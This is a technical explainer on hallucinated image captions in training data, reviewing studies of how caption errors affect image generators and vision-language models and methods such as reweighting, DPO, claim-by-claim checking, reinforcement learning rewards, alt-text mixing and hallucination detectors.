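*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) presents hallucination in captions as a significant threat to image generators. For the paper, researchers at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 400,000 web images with three sets of captions: the original text, captions from LLaVA-1.6 7B, and captions from Share-Captioner.

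To estimate how many objects in the captions were invented, the researchers had GPT-4o list the objects in each of 1,000 captions per set and judge three times whether each object was in the image. They then tested the generators with 800 prompts about colours, positions, quantities and other features. GPT-4o answered a yes/no question about each generated picture, such as whether a kitchen had a light blue floor.

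| Training captions | Length in words | Objects per caption | Invented objects | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The captions with the highest error rate produced the highest-scoring generator. Share-Captioner's captions contained roughly 1.3 invented objects each, compared with about 0.4 in the original text, yet the generator trained on them followed more prompts. They were also the longest captions, and their extra details may have made up for the errors. With 800 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over LLaVA could be due to chance.

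The scores for separate attributes don't show the expected harm either. The researchers observed that Share-Captioner made especially many errors about colour and spatial relations, but the generator trained on its captions scored highest of the three on both. It scored 53 percent for colour and 31 percent for position, compared with 44 and 30 percent for LLaVA's. The study can't show how much harm hallucination caused, because the captions differed in accuracy, length and style all at once.

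Another test has the same weakness. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the generator with the same random seed but different captions. The copies' predictions first moved apart, then stayed a roughly constant distance apart. This shows that training doesn't cancel out the differences between captions, but two accurate captions with different wording would give the same result.

### Giving suspicious words less weight

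The same researchers tried to reduce the harm without rewriting the captions. They used LLaVA to calculate each word's probability given only the words before it, because a word that is easy to predict without the image may come from the language prior. During training, they changed the weights of such words in the generator's cross-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to words in the caption, so that these words had less influence on the picture.

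The scores are a weak signal of which words are false. In 1,000 captions where a GPT-4o model had marked the false words, those words tended to score differently from the rest, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Many true words are also easy to predict. The best setting appears to reweight about 70 percent of the words, far more than could be false, because the paper, read literally, defines its threshold by the lowest 30 percent of scores and reweights everything above it.

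| Training captions | Position | Colour | Quantity | Other features | Average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% | 27.1 |
| Share-Captioner, reweighted | 33% | 55% | 20% | 64% | 43.0% | 24.6 |
| LLaVA | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% | 27.3 |
| LLaVA, reweighted | 27% | 56% | 12% | 66% | 40.3% | 31.5 |

Both averages rose by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. For LLaVA's captions, scores rose sharply for colour but fell sharply for quantity, and FID rose (lower is better). Deleting the suspicious words instead of reweighting them gave an average of 37.8 percent.

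Averages also varied widely with the threshold, from 33.3 to 43.0 percent, and three of the five settings did worse than training on LLaVA's captions without reweighting. The researchers seem to have chosen the best setting using the same prompts they report results on, so the gain may be smaller on new prompts.

The tables also appear to contradict each other. The table comparing thresholds attributes all its results to LLaVA's captions, but its best row, with an average of 43.0 percent, repeats every figure from the main results for Share-Captioner. The corresponding average for LLaVA in the main results is 40.3 percent. The paper is marked as work in progress and still has "XXX" in place of the number of captions, so these figures are better treated as provisional.

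### Can a few false captions help?

Some experiments suggest that a small amount of error in the training data improves a generator. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 models on deliberately damaged data. They replaced some of the category labels in the ImageNet collection with random ones, and swapped captions between images in CC3M, a set of captioned web images. The share of damaged examples ranged from 0 to 20 percent.

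Generators trained with up to 7.5 percent damaged examples generally produced more realistic and varied images than those trained on clean data. The text-based generators also had better CLIP-Scores. As the share of damaged examples rose further, almost every measure eventually got worse, though some remained better than with clean data.

Most hallucinations, unlike swapped captions, leave the rest of the caption correct. Chen and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 add errors of five levels of severity to CC3M captions, and found a similar pattern. This makes the result more relevant to generated captions, although GPT-4's errors may still have been more varied than a captioner's habitual mistakes.

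The researchers explain the benefit with a simplified model in which the images of each category follow a normal distribution. They represent label errors as random noise of strength γ in the label's embedding. After training, the generated images have

mean = m ÷ (1 + γ²)

covariance = S + γ² ÷ (1 + γ²) × ‖m‖² × I,

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the category's training images and I is the identity matrix. The noise shifts the centre slightly and spreads the images out. A limited sample usually varies less than the full population it comes from, by about 1 percent in variance for 100 examples, so a little extra spread can bring the generated images closer to the truth. The proof requires γ to be small, at most on the order of 1 ÷ √n for n examples.

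This is no reason to keep errors in captions, because a developer can get the same benefit without them. Chen and colleagues left the labels correct and added a small amount of random noise to their embeddings at each training step. On ImageNet, this worked much better than damaging the labels:

| Training method | FID |
|---|---|
| Clean labels | 9.44 |
| Some labels permanently wrong | 8.44 |
| Different labels wrong at each step | 8.13 |
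| Correct labels with noise in their embeddings | 7.00 |

Changing the errors during training also gave a slightly better result than keeping them fixed. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from random variation rather than from the false labels.

The results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who altered at least a quarter of the text and measured whether pictures followed detailed prompts. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can improve even if the generator gives someone a red hat when the prompt specifies a blue one. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a word that is always attached to the same wrong thing. Even when they confined the label errors to a group of overlapping categories, they chose the wrong label at random within that group.

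### Choosing captions for a current generator

For their 2026 generator i1, Zeng and colleagues compared five captioners from the Qwen family on the same ImageNet images. The choice of captioner had a large effect on how well the resulting generators followed prompts, and the team selected Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. But the captioners that produced better generators also tended to write longer captions, and the team did not measure how many errors the captions contained. The comparison therefore can't show whether accuracy or detail made the difference.

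Their test of caption length is more controlled because the same captioner wrote the short and long captions. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. For the last column, a language model expanded the prompts.

| Training captions | Original short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 60% long | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.73 |

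Testing with only short prompts would make long captions look harmful, because the generator trained on them had learned a great deal but needed prompts that resembled its training captions. Differences in caption length can therefore distort a comparison of accurate and inaccurate captions, and a fair test should match the prompts to each generator's training captions.

Longer captions can also have drawbacks that such benchmarks miss. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) report that dense, high-quality generated captions made images match prompts better but often made them less attractive and less varied. Captions of random length improved both attractiveness and prompt matching without reducing variety. According to the paper's supplement, the captioners received the images at a resolution of only 256 pixels, so some small details in the captions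 may be guesses.

Zeng and colleagues also tried giving each image five captions instead of one. On ImageNet images, this raised the score on one general benchmark, PRISM, from 50.8 to 51.9 and lowered the score on another, DPG, from 83.7 to 83.6. The benefit was greater with fewer images. Using several captions could also dilute an occasional error, such as a nonexistent fork mentioned in only one of the five, but it would not help if every caption mentioned the fork. For i1, the researchers used five captions per image for most datasets, and one or two for the rest.

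### True captions that become false

Developers can make an accurate caption wrong by cropping the image. Generators often train on square images, and cropping a 3:2 photograph to a square removes a third of its width. If the captioner described the whole photograph, the caption may mention a dog that is now missing or only partly visible, and the generator learns from the mismatched pair. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that training on such pairs helps explain why generators sometimes draw incomplete objects.

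To avoid the problem, they crop each image before captioning it. Captioning the cropped images gave a DPG score of 83.7 and a PRISM score of 50.8, compared with 83.2 and 51.3 for captioning the full images. One part of the paper describes cropping as better, but the main discussion describes the results as similar, which fits the figures. The cropped images were also smaller, so the comparison changed both the cropping and the image size. ImageNet photographs usually have their main subject near the centre, and the effect might be larger for wide scenes with important objects at the edges. Cropping first also makes captioning faster, so there is little reason not to do it.

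To reduce hallucination in two datasets of images of written text, the researchers gave the captioner the existing transcriptions and asked it to use them in describing the images. The same approach could supply a plant's name from a museum label or a bird's name from a photographer's notes, if the label or notes are correct.

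## Does removing errors from the captions make the trained model more accurate?

In Tencent's test, the largest so far, student models trained on captions with fewer errors wrote error-free descriptions more often. But the captions also differed in content and style, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing errors. Other methods have reduced caption errors with little loss of coverage, but few teams have trained a student model on the corrected captions.

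### A billion captions without error removal

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) built a captioner from LLaVA-1.5 and the language model LLaMA-3 8B. They ran it on about 1.3 billion web images to make the dataset Recap-DataComp-1B. They prompted it to be as descriptive as possible and had no step for finding false statements in the output. The captions were nearly five times as long as the original alt-text.

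GPT-4V rated 10,000 of the captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well they matched the image. The average was 4.14, compared with 3.71 for the alt-text. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent later had GPT-4o split 1,000 of the captions into single details and check each one. GPT-4o marked 24.9 percent of the details as false, and only 29.7 percent of the captions had no false details. The two results are compatible because a fluent caption that gets the main subject right can receive a good overall rating despite several mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, the alt-text identifies a buckle, which the generated caption calls a motorcycle charm.

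### How Tencent trained a more careful captioner

For their own dataset, Hunyuan-Recap100M, Zhang and colleagues trained the captioner in several steps:

1. GPT-4o drafted captions for images from five public datasets, drawing on each image's title for names and facts.
2. People corrected obvious errors, removed irrelevant details and kept 43,408 captions.
3. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these captions.
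4. The fine-tuned model wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images, and a critic picked the best and the worst. The critic consisted of two 72-billion-parameter models, one to split a caption into details and one to check each detail against the image.
5. The team trained the captioner to prefer the better caption, using 218,000 of these pairs.
6. When progress stalled, the improved captioner wrote new captions for 200,000 more images, and training continued on 139,000 new pairs.

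Steps 5 and 6 use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image with a better caption b and a worse caption w, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(b) ÷ p₀(b)) − log(p(w) ÷ p₀(w))]).

Here p is the probability that the captioner being trained assigns to a caption, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the captioner makes the better caption more likely than the reference copy does, and the worse caption less likely. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better caption and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

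Ordinary fine-tuning can only make the words of a training caption more likely, whether they are true or false. DPO can also make a false statement less likely, but it compares whole captions and doesn't identify which words are wrong. If the worse caption mentions an invented fork and a real lamp, and the better caption mentions neither, the loss makes both mentions less likely.

The critic would tend to rate short captions higher, so the captioner could learn to write shorter captions instead of more accurate ones. To prevent this, the team selected pairs so that the better and worse captions had similar lengths on average.

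Zhang and colleagues attribute the stall in step 6 to the fixed reference copy, whose preferences stop providing new information. They replaced the copy with the improved captioner and ran another round, which raised the share of error-free captions by 3.4 points.

### Were the captions really cleaner?

On images from Wukong, a Chinese web dataset, 48.3 percent of captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B had no false details, compared with 77.9 percent from the trained captioner. The share with at most two false details rose from 87.9 to 98.1 percent. The team also ran its captioner on images from two older datasets, which allows a comparison on the same pictures. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 captions.

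| Images | Captions | Details per caption | False details | Captions with no false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion's | CapsFusion | 2.6 | 14.0% | 72.3% |
| | Tencent's captioner | 6.9 | 5.4% | 73.9% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B's | Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| | Tencent's captioner | 6.6 | 5.6% | 73.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M's | Tencent's captioner | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

On the Recap-DataComp-1B images, the two sets of captions contain almost the same number of details, so the cleaner captions didn't become accurate by leaving things out. The cleaner captions have about 6.3 true details each, compared with about 5.2 in the older ones. The CapsFusion rows show why the error-free rate in the last column can mislead when captions differ in how much detail they contain. The two rates are nearly equal, although a much larger share of the details in the CapsFusion captions are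 wrong.

Not all of this improvement comes from DPO. Tencent started from a newer model than Li and colleagues did, and its captioner also saw the text that came with each image.

### What the students learned

The team then trained four student models of the same design, each on 20 million image-text pairs. One learned from alt-text, one from Recap-DataComp-1B, one from captions by the original Qwen2-VL-7B, and one from Hunyuan-Recap100M. The students described 1,000 images from DataComp, the collection behind Recap-DataComp-1B, and GPT-4o checked the descriptions. The team repeated the test after giving every student the same light instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests.

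| Training text | Error-free training captions | Student's error-free captions | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | not measured | 68.4% | 39.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7% | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | not measured on these images | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 77.9% | 73.9% | 71.9% |

The trained models' error rates are roughly in line with those of their captions. The model trained on the captions with the most errors had a slightly lower error rate than those captions, and the model trained on the cleanest captions had a slightly higher rate than its captions. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance would often produce gaps only a little smaller than the 4 points seen here.

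Even the 4-point drop for Hunyuan-Recap100M may come from the choice of images, because that dataset draws on several sources, while the students described only DataComp images. On the Recap-DataComp-1B images, which also come from DataComp, Tencent's captioner scored 73.3 percent, almost the same as its student's 73.9. These results show no sign of the large amplification that Hirota and colleagues reported.

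A smaller amplification is still possible, since the team didn't report how many details the students' captions contained. A student that mentions fewer things but gets a larger share of them wrong can keep the same number of error-free captions, as the BLIP student trained on ShareGPT4V captions nearly did.

The alt-text student scored 68.4 percent, compared with 33.8 for the Recap-DataComp-1B student, but a model trained on alt-text probably writes short captions with little in them to get wrong. After instruction tuning, which presumably taught it to write more, its score fell to 39.3 percent, below the tuned scores of all the students trained on generated captions. The scores of the students trained on Qwen2-VL-7B and Hunyuan-Recap100M captions hardly changed, so instruction tuning didn't erase what they had learned.

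### How much of the gain came from removing errors?

The comparison between the Recap-DataComp-1B and Hunyuan-Recap100M students exaggerates the effect of errors, because the Recap-DataComp-1B student was trained on different images, with shorter captions that contained fewer names. The student trained on captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B is a better control, because Tencent trained its captioner from that model. Compared with this control, the cleaned captions raised the error-free rate by 8.7 points before instruction tuning and 5.7 points after. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either gap, but the team trained only one student on each kind of caption.

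These two sets of captions also differ in more than their errors. The cleaned captions follow the style of the 43,408 reviewed examples and include facts from image titles. GPT-4o could also have favoured them, since it drafted those examples and judged the students. In Saito and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 75.8 when looking for errors in Share-Captioner's sentences but only 58.2 when looking for errors in its own. If the students learned GPT-4o's habitual mistakes, GPT-4o may have missed some of them.

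Cleaning the captions improved the students' general ability only slightly. The Hunyuan-Recap100M student averaged 59.4 on the team's 15 tests, and the Qwen2-VL-7B student averaged 58.3. One of the 15 scores is the error-free rate, and without it the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 points. After instruction tuning, the gap is 0.4 points. Developers who judge caption data only by question-answering tests could easily conclude that removing errors isn't worthwhile.

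The gain was larger on a test of naming the animals, landmarks, food and other subjects in 1,197 images. The Hunyuan-Recap100M student scored 43.8 percent, the Qwen2-VL-7B student 40.0, the alt-text student 36.3 and the Recap-DataComp-1B student 29.7. The students seem to have learned less about names from detailed captions that describe a landmark without naming it than from the original web text, so the names that Tencent's captioner took from image titles probably helped.

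### Better images, mostly from better prompts

Tencent also reports that its captions lowered the FID of the image generator Hunyuan-DiT by 17.1 points on an internal test and by 13.3 points on COCO. Most of this came from the prompts and not from training:

| Test | Original text as prompts | Generated captions as prompts | Generated captions as prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 62.4 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
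| COCO | 28.8 | 21.1 | 15.5 |

Giving the unchanged generator longer prompts produced 13.3 of the 17.1 points gained on the internal test and 7.7 of the 13.3 gained on COCO. Fine-tuning on two million captioned images added the remaining 3.8 and 5.6 points. The team didn't fine-tune a generator on uncleaned captions, so the experiment doesn't test whether removing errors helped.

### Checking claims one by one

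DPO changes the captioner. A developer can also leave the captioner alone and correct what it writes. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, began by asking which signals reveal an invented object in a long caption. They had people label the objects in captions by LLaVA-NeXT and compared four ways of finding the inventions:

- The captioner's own confidence in the word reached an AUROC of 57.5.
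- An object detector reached 61.5.
- Writing 40 more captions and counting how often the object appeared reached 73.5.
- Asking the captioner about the object on its own ("Is there a … in the photo?") reached 81.4.

Confidence and repetition failed completely to identify invented content after about the 192nd token. The researchers suggest that by then the model relies more on its own text than on the image, so it invents the same thing confidently and repeatedly. Asking the model a separate question removes that text from its context.

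Their method, CapMAS, applies this to every kind of claim. A language model splits the caption into claims, and a vision-language model receives each one with the image and the question "True or False?". The score for a claim is

suspicion = −log max(p(true) − p(false), ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number. (The paper prints "min" in place of "max", which would make every claim look suspicious.) The language model then rewrites the caption without the claims whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more errors and more true details.

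The researchers measured coverage by having a language model answer about 50 questions per image from the caption alone. They used GPT-4o to judge what share of the claims were true.

| Captioner | Checker | True claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | itself | 59.9% → 72.2% | 47.9% → 46.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | itself | 62.1% → 77.9% | 48.5% → 45.8% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | itself | 65.5% → 75.9% | 48.2% → 47.3% |
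| GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77.1% → 85.3% | 53.5% → 48.4% |
| GPT-4V | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 77.1% → 82.1% | 53.5% → 53.5% |

The percentages of true claims are useful for comparison but not as absolute values, because in another test the same judge marked only 62.8 percent of the claims in DOCCI's careful human captions as true.

The models removed many of their own errors but lost 1 to 3 points of coverage. With GPT-4V's captions, the result depended on which model did the checking. LLaVA-NeXT-13B raised accuracy most but lost 5 points of coverage, because it rejected correct details that it could not see itself. Losing these details might help a weak student, since KnowAda deliberately removes true details that the student can't make out. But Lee and colleagues didn't train students on the corrected captions, so nobody knows whether the more accurate captions would produce a more accurate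 student.

They also found that methods developed for short answers can fail on long captions. VCD, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 34.3 to 39.3 percent but lowered its share of true claims from 52.8 to 44.6 percent. OPERA changed both by less than half a percentage point.

### Rewarding the captioner for accuracy

Reinforcement learning doesn't use corrected captions. The model generates a caption, which is scored, and training then adjusts the model to score higher next time. It is hard to choose a score that the model can't raise by saying less. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* gives a clear example, using InstructBLIP and COCO's object lists.

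| Reward | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% |
| Few invented objects | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Few invented objects and high coverage | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

When the model was rewarded only for not inventing things, it learned to mention very little. The better reward combines precision and coverage in the same way as HalFscore. If an image contains ten objects and the model mentions only one of them, its precision is perfect but its reward is only 0.18. The researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its original word choices, partly to stop it from writing bare lists of objects.

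The second reward kept nearly all the coverage, although the captions shrank from 110 to 81 tokens. This is the best trade-off of any correction described here, but both the reward and the test cover only CHAIR's 80 object types, so neither penalises wrong colours, counts or positions. In one example, the original caption describes a pair of zebras fighting, while the trained model's caption describes several zebras, some "standing on top of each other". The reward doesn't depend on whether that description is true.

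The method doesn't need human object labels. When an object detector supplied the lists, the per-object rate was 7.8 percent, one percentage point higher than with COCO's labels. But the detector's mistakes then become part of the reward. If the detector misses a real lamp, the model loses points for mentioning it.

### Mixing generated captions with alt-text

Many developers keep some of the original alt-text alongside generated captions. This makes false statements rarer in the training data, without removing any of them, and brings back names and facts that the captioner left out.

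The clearest results come from CLIP models that Li and colleagues trained on different mixtures of alt-text and Recap-DataComp-1B captions. They tested how often a model chose the right category for an ImageNet photograph, and how often it ranked the right match first when pairing COCO images and captions.

| Share of alt-text | ImageNet category | COCO, caption for an image | COCO, image for a caption |
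|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |

The model trained only on generated captions was about half as accurate on ImageNet as the model trained on alt-text. Models trained on a mixture were much better at matching images and captions than models trained on either text alone, and with 80 percent alt-text, they were almost as accurate on ImageNet as the model trained on alt-text.

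Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple found the same pattern with a different captioner in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). They reported ImageNet accuracy of 65.7 percent with alt-text, 49.1 percent with short generated captions and 27.3 percent with longer ones. A mixture of alt-text and short captions reached 66.6 percent, and the best results came with about 40 to 50 percent alt-text.

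Missing names and unfamiliar style explain the drop better than hallucination does. One image in Recap-DataComp-1B has the alt-text "Western Kingbird". The generated caption describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak, which may be accurate but doesn't teach CLIP the name. Lai and colleagues counted more distinct names and things in alt-text than in any of their generated captions. The ImageNet test also uses very short texts, such as "a photo of a dog", that are very different from long captions. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output, so that the text no longer mattered, the model trained on longer captions scored 75.7 percent and the alt-text model 78.3, which suggests that the two encoders had learned nearly as much from the images.

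CLIP doesn't write captions, so these results can't show whether mixing reduces hallucination. For models that do write text, mixing seems less important. Lai and colleagues trained small vision-language models on various texts and gave them all the same instruction tuning. Dense generated captions alone gave the best average over nine tests, even though the researchers suspected that these captions contained the most hallucinations of all those tested. The average was 58.7, compared with 57.6 for alt-text and 58.2 for the two joined together. The tests mostly consist of questions about images, and the researchers didn't count false statements in captions written by the trained models.

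Image generators gained more. On GenEval, a generator scored 62.3 when trained on alt-text, 59.1 on longer generated captions and 67.4 on both. Alt-text probably helped by keeping the generator used to short prompts like GenEval's. Giving suspicious words less weight may also limit the harm from errors in a generator's training captions, but results so far are uncertain.

### Can models find the errors that remain?

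Automatic correction depends on recognising false statements, which becomes harder as captioners improve. In HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues tested 21 detectors on about 104,000 sentences that people had labelled, most of them from image captions. The table shows the best detector's result for five of the captioners.

| Captioner | Sentences with an error | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | 26.6% | 85.4 |
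| Llama-4 | 14.8% | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8 |

The newer captioners make fewer but subtler errors. Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector on average, with a score of 79.8, but no detector did much better than guessing on Gemini-3-Pro's own captions.

A weak detector can still be useful if a developer has more captions than it needs. When Saito and colleagues kept only the fifth of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, the share with errors fell from 8.2 to 5.0 percent. The only student model they tested was a CLIP model. They used a detector to select about a million captions from a set of five million, and selected another million at random for comparison. Given a COCO caption, the student ranked the matching image in its top five 58.6 percent of the time after training on the detector's selection and 56.3 percent after training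 on the random one. The detector's selection gave better results on three of four such tests.

This kind of filtering is complicated by detectors' tendency to give higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption. In HalDec-Bench, the first sentence did have the fewest errors. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became rarer again after the sixth. The later sentences in these captions are often general remarks about mood or setting, which make few checkable claims. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that invented objects become more likely towards the end of a caption. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring sentences may therefore favour the opening and closing remarks and discard the specific details in the middle that made generated captions attractive.

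Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, collected captions from Gemini-3-Pro for 1,000 images, averaging more than 200 words, and had people correct them. The share of captions with at least one error depended heavily on the kind of image:

| Images | Captions with an error |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 26% |
| Charts | 41% |
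| Screenshots | 68% |
| Film frames | 88% |
| Posters | 90% |

Qwen3.5-397B, the best model at marking wrong words, found 16 percent of them, and only 15 percent of the words it marked were wrong. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting every word it marked would remove far more correct words than wrong ones.

The same models scored much higher on artificial errors. Wang and colleagues had one model insert mistakes into the corrected captions and removed any that another model could spot without seeing the image. The best score on the remaining mistakes was 0.66. The artificial test ranked the models in much the same order as the test on real errors, so it can help a developer choose a detector but not estimate how many real errors that detector will catch.

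### When the checker shares the captioner's blind spots

In one DetailVerifyBench example, the caption for a screenshot of the row of application icons on a Mac mentions a Safari icon that isn't there. Most of the models missed the mistake, presumably because Safari is nearly always in that row. If the captioner and the checker have both learned this pattern, the captioner will mention the missing icon and the checker will accept it.

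Saito and colleagues paired each sentence in their benchmark with a random image and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to the sentence. The model assigned higher probability to false sentences than to true ones. False statements may often be more typical of ordinary text than true ones, which would help explain both why captioners write them and why other models fail to catch them.

Suppose that a caption dataset contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. Fifty of the false claims are scattered mistakes, and the checker catches 80 percent of these. The other fifty describe things one would expect to see, such as forks on a laid table, and the checker catches 10 percent of these. It also wrongly removes 5 percent of the 900 true claims.

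| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 900 | 855 |
| Scattered errors | 50 | 10 |
| Expected errors | 50 | 45 |
| Share of claims that are false | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Share that are expected errors | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Cleaning the captions lowers their overall error rate by 40 percent, but expected errors remain almost as common. A student model that always picks the more likely option would have avoided many of the scattered errors anyway, so cleaning may help it less than that drop suggests.

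Self-rewarding methods run the greatest risk, since a model can't catch the mistakes that it would repeat when asked directly.

Combining different detectors helps somewhat. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini, the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions rose to 73.9, 4.2 points higher than the better of the two alone. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions it reached only 57.9, possibly because models trained on similar text learn many of the same associations.

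People can catch more of these errors, but having them check a whole training set would be too expensive. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each caption that proved correct and 17 yuan for each one with errors. At those prices, checking all 100 million captions in Hunyuan-Recap100M would cost more than a billion yuan.
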